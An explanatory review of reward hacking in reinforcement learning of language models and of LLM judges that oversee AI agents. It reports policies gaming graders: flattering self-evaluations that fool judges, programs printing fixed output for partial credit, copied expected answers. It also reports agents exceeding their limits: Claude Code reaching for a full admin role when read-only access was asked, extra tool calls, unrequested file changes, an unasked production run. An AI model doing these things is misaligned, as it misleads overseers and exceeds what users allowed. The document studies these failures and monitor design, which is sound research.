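The policy wrote 256 responses per training step, so exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. The policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest judge error rate in only 6 of the 12 runs, and it was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. The policy never learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs.

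Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune it to produce them. Without that fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

Near misses need no such help, because many models already write them often. If 5 percent of a policy's responses run a word or two over a limit and the judge passes 80 percent of those, the exposure is about 10, five times the lowest level at which a pattern spread. That threshold comes from one small model and a different kind of error, so it may not apply to word limits, but near misses clearly avoid the first obstacle that kept the worthless answers rare.

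All the exploitation happened on hard problems. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread. The vulnerable judges accepted 61 to 67 percent of all responses to those problems, so an accepted exploit scored little better than its group's average. On hard problems they accepted only 19 to 23 percent, and each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy ones.

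Lyu and colleagues point out that training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge passes 80 percent of near misses. Training will reinforce them if the judge passes only 30 percent of responses overall, but discourage them if the policy improves until the judge passes 95 percent. If the judge instead gives graded scores and prefers longer responses, a longer near miss will stay above the average, and training will keep reinforcing it to the end.

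A grader that repeatedly makes the same errors can still do little harm to the model it trains. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks whose standard tests always accept certain wrong programs, and compared it with a copy trained with much larger sets of tests. After 400 steps, the weak tests had inflated the first model's reward by 8.37 points, but it scored only 0.20 points lower than the copy on new tasks. The undeserved reward did not grow during training, and the untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs.

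The variety of the errors may explain why. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so no single habit would have earned undeserved reward across many tasks. But the habit of adding a little extra detail could earn such reward on every prompt with a word limit. A grader that overlooks small overruns therefore seems more like the tolerance in the arithmetic experiment than like Zhang's faulty tests.

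Both outcomes occur with judges that grade against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the criteria for which policies gained credit during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39 to 65 percent under a weak judge of medical answers but showed no such trend under a strong judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

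### A model that stopped translating into English

Training against a judge can also sharply reduce a model's compliance with a simple requirement. Raj and colleagues at Gnani.AI built a model for English and eight Indian languages. In an unreleased experiment, they trained one version against an LLM judge that compared pairs of responses. That version improved by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 points on a general knowledge test. But when it was asked to translate into English, the share of its outputs in the required script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 percent. It often copied the Indian-language source text instead of translating it.

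The same model's F1 scores also fell by 24 to 38 points on questions that call for a short phrase from a passage. Its answers contained the right phrase about as often as before, but it now put the phrase in a full sentence. This is closer to a near miss than the translation failure is, since only the form of the answer is wrong. A judge of general helpfulness may well prefer the full sentence.

Raj and colleagues explain the losses as damage to behaviour that the reward does not measure. As evidence, they moved the model's weights further in the direction that judge training had taken them, and the short-answer scores fell further. This explanation is incomplete for the translation failure, because an appendix lists script consistency as part of the reward in this experiment.

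The script reward may have contributed to the failure. If it favoured answers in the same script as the prompt, copying the source would have scored higher than translating it. This is only a conjecture, but the team had seen something similar before, when a model trained with a reward for Indian languages alone learned to answer English prompts in Indian scripts. The compliance figures also don't show how the judge scored outputs in the wrong script, so they don't prove that it overlooked them.

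The model Gnani.AI released is a clearer case of an unrewarded requirement. Its training covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured output and office tasks, with no reward for using the right language. On a set of reading questions in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent. During training, English responses had received 0.17 more reward on average, almost entirely because of the structured-output and office tasks. English was associated with higher scores without being deliberately rewarded, much as the 101st word is in the illustration.

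The judge-trained model could regain its ability to translate. When Raj and colleagues trained it to imitate the word choices of the version it had started from, its translation scores returned to their earlier level, within measurement error, even though none of the imitation exercises involved translation.

### Compliance before and after preference training

If graders systematically reward small violations, compliance might fall after training on human or AI preferences. The available measurements from before and after training mostly show small changes, with some increases and some decreases.

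*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) started from a model that followed every instruction on 52.7 percent of the prompts in IFEval, the test of explicit constraints. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raised this to 54.9 percent, while REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 53.8 percent. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a similar gain from DPO for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 32.4 to 34.0 percent under the strict check.

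In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning with ready-made reward models improved results on InFoBench, a test with open-ended requirements, but worsened them on IFEval, where many constraints concern format or length. This pattern fits the weaknesses of reward models. Training on checklist scores improved both results. In *SciIF* (2026), where the reward came from verifying constraints on answers to scientific problems, the share of single constraints that the model satisfied rose from 5.0 to 11.7 percent. On IFEval, the trained model also wrote fewer of the introductory remarks that break strict formats.

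These studies report how many constraints a model satisfied, not how far it missed the others. A pass rate can therefore rise while near misses become more common. Suppose that, of 100 responses with a word limit, 60 comply before training, 10 are slightly over and 30 are far over. After training, 65 comply, 30 are slightly over and 5 are far over. The pass rate has risen by 5 points and near misses have tripled, as the GRPO illustration predicts for early training.

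No published study seems to compare the sizes of violations before and after RLHF. The comparison would need only a set of prompts with word limits, responses from the model before and after training, and a program that records how many words each response is over the limit. Testing several checkpoints saved during training would also show whether near misses keep increasing after large overruns have disappeared.

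## Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards

A grader that overlooks a small violation rewards it by accident. If the grader does catch the violation, the developer still has to decide how much credit to give. With a 100-word limit, an all-or-nothing reward gives a 101-word response zero. A fractional reward, which is the share of constraints met, gives the response credit for the other constraints it meets, but gives the same credit to a 300-word response that meets those constraints. A graded reward shrinks as the violation grows, so the 101-word response scores higher than the 300-word one.

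### Three rewards for one model

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a rubric for each prompt and an LLM judge that checked every criterion. They compared an all-or-nothing reward, a fractional reward and an equal mix of the two. Their test, also called AdvancedIF, has 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of about six to ten criteria written by human experts. A response passes only if it meets every criterion.

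| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half and half | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

One of the published averages seems to be wrong, which weakens their apparent support for stricter rewards. The mixed reward's average is given as 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8. Its score for complex instructions is also 55.7, so that number may have been copied by mistake. With the corrected average, the mixed reward did slightly worse than the fractional one.

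The all-or-nothing reward had the highest average, but the fractional reward did best on instructions from earlier turns, by 8 points. On complex instructions, the fractional reward left the model almost 11 points worse than before training. He et al. call the comparison preliminary, and swings this large in opposite directions are hard to interpret without repeated runs. The test also favours the all-or-nothing reward because both give no partial credit, so a model trained on the fractional reward might meet more criteria in total and still pass less often.

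By simple arithmetic, a judge's errors on single criteria seem to distort the all-or-nothing reward more than the fractional one, although He and colleagues suggest the reverse may be true. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria and the judge wrongly fails 5 percent of those a response meets. A perfect response then loses its entire all-or-nothing reward 34 percent of the time, while its fractional reward falls by only 0.05 on average. Overlooked violations also change the all-or-nothing reward more. If the judge doesn't notice that an otherwise perfect response is one word over a 100-word limit, the all-or-nothing reward rises from 0 to 1 and the fractional one from 0.875 to 1.

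*Rubrics to Tokens* made a similar comparison with smaller models. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a model met every requirement.

| Model | Test | Before training | Fractional | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 83.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdvancedIF | 44.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 69.7 | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvancedIF | 29.5 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
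| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 70.6 | 68.2 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AdvancedIF | 33.4 | 36.3 | 35.3 |

In five of the six comparisons, models trained with the fractional and all-or-nothing rewards scored less than 1.5 points apart, and neither reward led in all five. In the sixth, Llama on IFEval, the all-or-nothing reward led by 8 points. Llama's training with the fractional reward became unstable, and the model's accuracy on the training prompts dropped sharply.

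The paper's explanation is that a fractional reward is ambiguous. If a prompt asks for a title and at most 100 words, a 101-word response with a title and a 100-word response without one both earn 0.5. The reward then doesn't favor either response in training or show which constraint each one missed.

The paper's remedy is to use a second model to estimate which tokens are relevant to each constraint, then reward or penalise those tokens more heavily in training. Adding this to the all-or-nothing reward raised Llama's IFEval score from 76.2 to 79.5. The method suits a ban on a particular word, because the fault is in one place. It should help less with a word limit, where every word contributes equally to the excess.

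### Paying for programs that merely run

Partial credit is risky when a model can earn it without making progress on the task. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to solve programming-contest problems in Lua, a less common language. A program normally earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. In two further runs, a program that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2.

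| Reward for a program that runs but fails | Solved, held-out contest problems | Solved, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| 0.2, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.2, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

The models given partial credit often introduced their answer as a "draft", then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0". The drop on the held-out problems is large, but the second benchmark is weaker evidence because two other runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9 and 21.6 percent on it. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs for passing just the tests shown in the problem, and the models learned to copy the expected answers into their code.

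Lowering the partial reward below 0.2 may have no effect, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the change. Suppose none of the 32 programs in a group is correct, but four run without an error. Each of the four gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the partial reward is 0.2 or 0.02. The amount matters only once the group contains a correct program. With one correct program and a partial reward of 0.2, the correct program gets an advantage of 5.19 and the four others get 0.79 each. On hard problems, where correct programs are rare, a small partial reward can therefore drive most of the learning.

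Whether a program runs without an error is a poor measure of how close it is to being correct. The number of words over a limit is a better measure of how close a response is to meeting the limit, but it measures only that constraint. For example, a model can meet a 100-word limit by deleting the sentence that answers the question.

Models can also exploit all-or-nothing rewards. Early in their work, He and colleagues found that their model added remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which led the judge to pass bad responses. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

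### Why a middling reward can stall training

Partial credit can slow training even when the grader makes no mistakes and the response deserves its reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain this with a simplified model in which a policy chooses among a fixed set of responses. Each response *y* has a number *z*(*y*), called its logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. In the simplest case, where training on one response doesn't directly change the logits of others, the logit changes at this rate:

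d*z*(*y*)/d*t* = π(*y*) · (*r*(*y*) − *V*)

Here π(*y*) is the response's current probability, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *V* is the policy's average reward. A response's logit rises when its reward is above average, and it rises faster the more often the policy already gives that response. The logit of a common response that is slightly better than average can therefore rise faster than that of a rare response that is much better.

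One of their simulations starts with five possible responses. The best has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, and a middling one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5. Three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining probability, so the average reward is 0. The last column shows what happens if the developer also gives the middling response a reward of −1, which lowers the average to −0.9.

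| Response | Probability | Rate of change, middling response earns 0.8 | Rate of change, middling response earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Middling | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

When the middling response earns 0.8, its logit rises eight times as fast as the best response's. The best response becomes less likely at first because the middling one takes up more of the total probability. Once the policy gives the middling response almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best response still beats that average by 0.2, but it is now so rare that its logit hardly moves. If the middling response earns −1, the policy moves towards the best response from the start.

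Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If *p* is its starting probability, the time to reach a near-optimal reward grows at least as fast as *p*^(−14/13) with the middling reward, and at most as fast as 1/*p* without it. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly, by a factor of only about 1.7 when *p* becomes a thousand times smaller, although real delays may exceed the lower bound.

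A proportionate penalty describes how good a response is, and a near miss may deserve a score of 0.8. Given this result, though, training may reach the best response sooner if the near miss gets a much lower score.

This argument applies only when the middling response earns more than the policy's starting average, is more likely than the best response, and differs enough from it. Shang and colleagues show that when a model represents the two responses similarly, rewarding the middling one needn't block the best one, because training on either makes both more likely. Under some conditions, withholding the reward from the middling response keeps the policy from ever reaching the best one. A 101-word answer and the same answer with one word removed are very similar, so partial credit for this kind of near miss may be fairly safe. Partial credit seems more likely to block the best response when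 the middling one meets an easy constraint and ignores a hard one.

### An easy constraint and a hard one

Shang and colleagues tested that second situation with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They added the same two constraints to thousands of ordinary prompts and trained the model with GRPO. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

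In the first pair, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Before training, the model met the verb constraint much more often than the alphabet constraint. With partial credit, it learned only the verb constraint. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

The second pair required exactly 13 numbers and every word on a new line. The model was about equally likely to meet each constraint at the start, and both rewards generally worked. Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 1B showed the same contrast on other pairs.

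The all-or-nothing reward fails when full success is too rare. Each group in the Qwen experiment had 96 responses. If the model meets both constraints once in a hundred attempts, 62 percent of groups contain a fully compliant response. At once in a thousand, only 9 percent do. In the rest, every response earns 0, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

Partial credit can solve this problem. For two other pairs, Qwen quickly learned both constraints with partial credit, even though one constraint in each pair was much easier at the start. The all-or-nothing reward failed on one of those pairs. So a difference in starting difficulty is a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict which reward will work.

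These results help explain why the all-or-nothing reward suited Llama 4 Maverick. Before training, the model met every criterion on about half of the AdvancedIF prompts, so it probably had many full successes to learn from. A weaker model that meets each of ten independent constraints 70 percent of the time would meet all ten in about 3 percent of its responses.

A developer can also change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite work by Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2026), who gave partial credit at first, when the model almost never fully succeeded, and later switched to an all-or-nothing reward. This worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

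### Reward shapes for a word limit

A word limit gives the developer more choice, because a program can measure the violation exactly. One option is a linear penalty, or ramp, that starts at the limit. Another is a ramp that starts before it. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, used the second kind to train models that reason about images. For a response of *n* tokens, a maximum length *L* and a buffer of *B* tokens before the maximum, the penalty is:

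penalty = min(−(*n* − (*L* − *B*))/*B*, 0)

Sarch and colleagues set the buffer to 2,048 tokens and applied the penalty near the model's maximum output length. The same formula can be scaled down to a limit of 100 words with a 20-word buffer. The table compares this version with a step of −1, a ramp of the same slope that starts at the limit, and a combination that subtracts 0.5 for any violation plus 0.005 for each word over the limit.

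| Words | Step | Ramp from the limit | Ramp inside the limit | Step plus ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 101 | −1 | −0.05 | −1.05 | −0.505 |
| 120 | −1 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −0.60 |
| 200 | −1 | −5.00 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

The ramp that starts at the limit barely penalises 101 words, so a slightly better choice of detail could outweigh the violation. Starting the ramp below the limit helps by pushing the policy towards 80 words, where accidental overruns are rare. The violation itself can still be outweighed, because a 101-word output is penalised only 0.05 more than a 100-word one.

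That safety margin also penalizes responses that meet the limit. In Vero, a perfect response earns 1 before the length penalty, so under the scaled formula a perfect answer of exactly 100 words would earn 0, although it breaks no rule and the user may want all 100 words. The penalty makes more sense for Vero's purpose, because a model that reaches its maximum length has to stop, often before it has finished its answer. The penalty never goes below −1 because no response can exceed that length.

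A step penalty can also train a policy to leave a safety margin, without penalising compliant answers. Suppose the limit is 100 words and a policy's response lengths vary around its target with a standard deviation of 5 words. If the target is 100 words, about 46 percent of responses are too long, which lowers the average reward by 0.46. The reduction is 0.14 at a target of 95 words and 0.02 at 90. The policy therefore gets a higher average reward with a slightly lower target, even though the penalty for any single response is always 0 or −1.

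The step penalty gives a policy that writes about 200 words every time no incentive to move closer to the limit, because every response earns the same −1. A ramp does, because 190 words score better than 200. The combined penalty does too, and it also takes off 0.5 at the first extra word. It ranks responses correctly for a reader who is harmed more by longer overruns, but the size of the initial step is still a judgement about what the limit is for. No published experiment seems to compare these four penalty shapes on a word limit and measure how many near misses remain.

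### When compliance is the only thing that pays

All these reward shapes share a weakness when used alone, because a short text that ignores the question can fully satisfy the word limit. The shrinking answers that *LIFT* reported came from a reward that was in effect all-or-nothing. Its checker gave every failing response the same tiny reward, with no extra credit for near misses.

Fractional rewards have the same problem. A widely used training recipe from Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) adds one to five checkable constraints to an ordinary request and sets the reward to the share of constraints the policy meets. Their public training set has 95,373 such prompts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* used this recipe on five small model configurations, which met more constraints after training but gave worse answers.

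Much stronger models can show the same fault. On one prompt that required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker passed it, but three LLM judges gave it an average of 2.00 for quality. The model's answer to the same request without the constraint had scored 9.33.

The paper's remedy, CALIF, adds a rough test of whether a response still answers the request. It measures how likely the response's tokens are, on average, under the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, given the request without its constraints. An answer such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would presumably score very low.

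Rewarding likelihood directly fails, because the policy learns to write predictable text such as repeated phrases. CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper bound for each prompt. The original policy writes one answer with the constraints in view and one without them, and the likelihoods of these two answers normally become the bounds. A response between them earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint, and a response above the upper bound earns nothing. For a prompt with two constraints, the rewards are:

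| Likelihood of the response | Meets neither | Meets one | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Between the bounds | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Above the upper bound | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus is small enough that meeting another constraint always raises the reward more, as long as the response stays below the upper bound. With five constraints, the most in this training set, each one is worth 0.2. The bonus mostly affects the ranking of responses that comply equally well. CALIF also needs no extra judge or reward model, because training already keeps a copy of the original policy.

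On Pyatkin IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 percent to 34.64 percent with CALIF and to 44.93 percent with the ordinary recipe. GPT-5.6 Sol rated answer quality at 4.51 out of 10 before training, 4.59 after CALIF and 2.96 after the ordinary recipe. On three tests that grade responses against rubrics, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checkers alone beat them in 14. On the complex instructions in AdvancedIF, for example, Qwen3-1.7B passed 18.1 percent before training, 12.4 percent after training on the checkers alone and 19.3 percent with CALIF.

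CALIF preserved more quality but achieved only 43 percent of the ordinary recipe's gain in constraint satisfaction. Some loss of quality may also be unavoidable, because an answer that avoids a common letter is harder to write well. On prompts where the original model failed the constraints and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points with the ordinary recipe and by 0.28 with CALIF. This suggests that most of the loss was avoidable, though CALIF passed fewer prompts and may have passed the easier ones.

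Weng and colleagues protected answer quality more directly by adding a judge's quality score to the reward. This takes more compute, and it can let a well-written near miss beat a compliant response. CALIF avoids this last problem. If a 100-word limit is the only constraint, a 101-word answer earns 0 however well it answers the question.

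## Overseeing small violations by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files, running commands or making payments. Someone can trim a 101-word text to meet a 100-word limit before publishing it, but an agent that pays a $1,010 invoice despite a $1,000 approval limit has already spent the money. Developers therefore use LLM judges to check each action before the agent takes it, or to review the record of a session afterwards.

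### How far over, and how much harm

An agent narrowly misses a constraint if it makes that payment, edits one file outside its permitted folder, or makes an eleventh tool call when the limit is ten. Any of these violations may be harmless or serious. The file could be a scratch note or the settings of a live website, and the eleventh call could repeat a search or email every customer.

How far an agent exceeds a limit is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. A company might set a $1,000 approval limit so that a person checks large payments. An agent that pays a $1,010 invoice without asking exceeds the limit by only $10 but skips the whole check. If the invoice is fake, the company loses the full $1,010.

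Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was asked to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the attempt.

In a review of flagged sessions, Anthropic had a model rate harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file counts as 0, deleting rows from a live database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10. A second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, to separate harm the user requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

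### When small overruns add up

A word limit applies to one response, but an agent's limits often cover a whole day or team. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), purchases over $100 need approval and total spending may not exceed $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day satisfy the first rule, but their $270 total breaks the second. A judge that evaluates one purchase at a time can't detect this without a running total.

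Small breaches also add up when a judge tolerates them. If it passes any payment up to 5 percent over a $1,000 limit, 40 payments of $1,030 all pass, for a total excess of $1,200.

When several agents share a limit, each may be unable to see the total. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of 10 and each spend 6. Each agent correctly finds that its own spending is within the budget, but together they spend 12. One remedy is a central ledger that checks the total before each purchase. Another is to give each agent a fixed share, such as 5, although one agent then can't use what the other leaves unspent.

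*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) applies its proposed ledger to a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, but the company wants no more than $250,000 at risk in a day. Checks on individual orders let the total overshoot that limit by a factor of 2.4. The ledger counts the loss the company couldn't recover from each order, so a cancellable order uses less of the budget than a final one at the same price.

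### How often agents exceed their limits

*CCTU* tested nine models released by early 2026 on 200 tasks with constraints such as limits on the number of tool calls and the length of the final answer. Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of its attempts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87 percent. Of the resource limits, models most often exceeded the one on total tool calls. *CCTU* suggests that training may be responsible, since it rewards models for eventually finishing a task by trial and error.

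GPT-5.2 solved the most tasks without any violation, at 18 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 broke more constraints but was better at correcting itself after feedback. When corrected violations are allowed, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 percent of tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 25 percent. *CCTU* labels each constraint as satisfied, satisfied after correction or unsatisfied, so the labels don't distinguish exceeding a call limit by one from exceeding it by ten.

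Coding agents also do more than users ask. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the files in a project before and after each run. When the task was to run or test a function, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in only 0.5 percent of runs, but it left behind unrequested files in 79 percent and changed unrelated existing files in 8.5 percent. An extra test script probably does little harm, but a change to an existing file may break something. A judge that checks only whether the agent finished the task would miss both.

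### Severity scores for 2,904 coding sessions

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety company Apollo Research, provides the most direct evidence on whether judges can grade an agent's violations. Apollo had a language model insert failures of chosen severities into real coding sessions, including exposed passwords, unwanted deletions and ignored instructions. Sixteen judges then scored 2,904 session records, called trajectories, from 1 for no issue to 10 for catastrophic, irreversible harm. Apollo told each judge which kind of failure to look for, but not where it was or how severe it was meant to be.

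On average, the best judges' scores tracked severity well. Claude Opus 4.8's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, and GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 0.9 points. But judges could still disagree sharply about how serious a single error was. Apollo Research chose two cases to illustrate these differences. In the first, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, correctly noting that such tokens are public by design.

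| Judge | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gave both cases the same score. Claude Opus 4.8 put them in the right order, but 2 points apart instead of 6. If a score of 7 triggered a human review, GPT-5.5 would send both cases to a reviewer, and Opus would send neither. Of these seven judges, only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would send just the serious case.

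The disagreement is partly about what severity means. Sonnet 4.6 detected the unauthorised production run but scored it 2, partly because the pipeline finished without errors. That score is defensible as a measure of actual harm, but potential harm seems more important for oversight because the same action could corrupt live data next time.

Averaging the scores of judges from different companies reduced the error. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together had an average error of 0.85 points. Running the same judge again helped much less, since it tends to repeat its own bias. Apollo Research picked the best combinations using the same data it tested them on, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

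The reference scores also came from language models, though these were told which failure had been inserted. The researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 reference scores they checked by hand. A judge whose scores correlate highly with the reference scores agrees with that pipeline, but it may still measure harm incorrectly. The study also varied severity across different failures, so it doesn't show how a judge's score changes when an agent exceeds the same limit by 1, 5 or 20 percent.

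### Long logs and rare violations

For most of Apollo's judges, ignored instructions were the hardest failures to score. Do and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared three judges with people on 200 agent logs. Three annotators labelled each log, and the majority label counted as the human judgment. The table gives the share of logs on which each judge agreed with that label, followed in brackets by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

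| Check | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the required files | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Followed the instructions | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Left the environment intact | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Avoided wasting resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

To check whether an agent followed its instructions, a judge has to track every action in a long log and decide whether the combined result meets every requirement. Do and colleagues examined the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements occurred in exceptionally long logs.

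The 98 percent figures provide almost no evidence about whether Sonnet 4.5 can find a violation. On 200 logs, 98 percent agreement means four disagreements. If the judge and the annotators had flagged even one log in common, kappa would have been about 0.3 or higher, so a kappa of −0.01 implies that they never flagged the same log. A judge that flagged nothing would therefore have agreed with the annotators at least as often. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations. With at most four real violations for each of these checks, the sample is too small to measure detection.

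### Rejecting correct work

Models that judge written responses often pass violations that people catch, while models that review code can flag violations that aren't there. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware modules, written in code that engineers use to design chips. Each pair had one correct and one buggy module for the same specification, and a simulation confirmed which was which. The models saw one module at a time.

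| Reviewer | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The 12 models rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct modules. Eleven missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs. In total, the models wrongly rejected 325 modules and wrongly accepted 59. A developer who measured only missed bugs would think GPT-4.1 was better than Claude Haiku 5.5.

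Some reviewers misapplied the rules of the hardware language. Others invented requirements about timing or coding style that weren't in the specification, much as a judge might fail an output for using "instruct" when the prompt bans only "teach". Asking for the reasoning before the verdict and telling the model to trace the code step by step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70 to 86 percent. Majority voting over five runs of the same model didn't help.

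Some apparent false alarms are real defects. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six newer models review short Python and Java programs. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 16.0 percent of the programs labelled correct. Further checks found that 79 of the programs labelled correct were defective. With corrected labels, the models had rejected 5.9 percent of the correct programs.

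Many of these defects were near misses. In 29 programs, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, such as when an integer was too large for the language to store. If those programs count as correct, the false rejection rate is 8.7 percent instead of 5.9 percent. A reviewer's measured strictness therefore depends partly on whether the benchmark counts programs with small faults as correct.

### Six real alarms out of 56

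When violations are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them break a rule. A judge that catches 60 percent of violations finds 6 and misses 4. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990 actions, it raises about 50 false alarms. The reviewer receives about 56 alarms, of which 6 are real.

If *p* is the share of actions that are violations, *t* the share of violations the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable actions it wrongly flags, then:

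share of alarms that are real = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to three invented judges and to the automated check in Claude Code, assuming 10 violations per 1,000 actions throughout.

| Judge | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 5% | 6.0 | 49.5 | 11% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 10.0 | 49.5 | 17% |
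| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 55% |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 9.3 | 84.2 | 10% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 8.3 | 4.0 | 68% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth would make most alarms real, whereas catching every violation would barely raise the share that are real. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check that reduces false alarms. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about what the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. However, it also raised the share of violations missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

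The estimate of missed violations comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Violations may also be much rarer than 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, only about 17 percent of the two-stage check's alarms would be real. The same arithmetic applies to code review. Farrag calculates that when 30 percent of programs are buggy, 12 percent of the rejections from explain-and-fix reviews are of correct code, and that this share rises to 35 percent when 10 percent of programs are buggy. If only 1 percent were buggy, about 85 percent of rejections would be of correct code.

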